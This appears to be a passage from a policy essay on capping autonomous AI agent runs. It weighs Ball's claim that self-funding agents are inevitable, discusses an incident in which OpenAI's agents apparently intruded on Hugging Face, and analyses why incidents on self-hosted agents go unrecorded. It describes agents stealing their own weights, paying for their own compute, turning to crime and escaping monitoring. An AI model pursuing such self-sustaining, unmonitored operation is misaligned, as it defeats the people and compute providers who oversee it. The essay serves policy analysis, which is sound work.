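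The first two parts are plausible but show only that such agents are possible. The third is a bigger problem for a cap, because a person who deliberately releases an agent will leave out the timer. OpenAI's agents would also have had to steal their own model's weights to run elsewhere, whereas an agent built on a published model could download them.

Ball calls the cost of running large models the only natural limit on how far such agents can spread. At the price Hyperstack charged in July, an agent that rented a machine for Kimi K3 would have to earn about $46,000 a month, though sharing the machine or using a smaller model would cost far less. Ball expects some agents to do freelance work online, where competition would push their pay down to what they need to keep running, and others to turn to crime. He says he can't tell whether there will be few such agents or vast numbers.

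An autonomy cap would have no effect on an agent like this, because there would be no operator to step in and nobody for a court to fine. Compute providers would have more influence, because they could switch off the machine when the bill went unpaid.

None of the incidents described here involved an agent that paid for its own computing. The closest case, at OpenAI, ran on the company's budget, and the company could end it within a day of finding out. Ball may be right that the remaining steps are short, but he supports his claim of inevitability with an argument about incentives and some private conversations.

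### Who gets recorded

These cases are a poor sample of long agent runs because they include only runs that somebody noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by an autonomous agent system on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, after an alert about something else. Dream Security learned of the Taiwan operation from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. If the attackers had kept those files private, the operation might have stayed unknown or passed for ordinary hacking.

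Providers' figures have the same limit. One Anthropic study draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so it excludes attackers Anthropic missed and those who never used Claude. Anthropic also says that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel ones and do not represent typical misuse.

Unreported incidents matter most when comparing providers' customers with people who run their own agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that the public learns of half the serious incidents on providers' services and one in 20 of those on self-hosted agents. Ten recorded incidents on providers' services would then imply 20 actual ones, and two on self-hosted agents would imply 40. A cap on providers would cover most of the recorded incidents but only a third of the actual ones. Nobody knows the true detection rates, but the rate is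 probably higher for providers' services, because self-hosted agents have no outside monitor and their operators can delete the logs.

Incidents that attract publicity are also more likely to be recorded. Victims of hacking investigate, and security companies gain customers by publishing what they find. An agent that quietly makes bad decisions in a company's accounts for a month attracts no such attention. Labs may also be more willing to disclose an incident when the other party has already gone public, as Hugging Face had.

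Runs that go well are even less likely to be recorded than runs that go wrong. Without records of both, nobody can calculate how often a ten-hour run causes harm, or whether it is riskier than ten one-hour runs. Osogami's rule would require that evidence before allowing agents to work longer, and currently only the companies that host agents can collect it.
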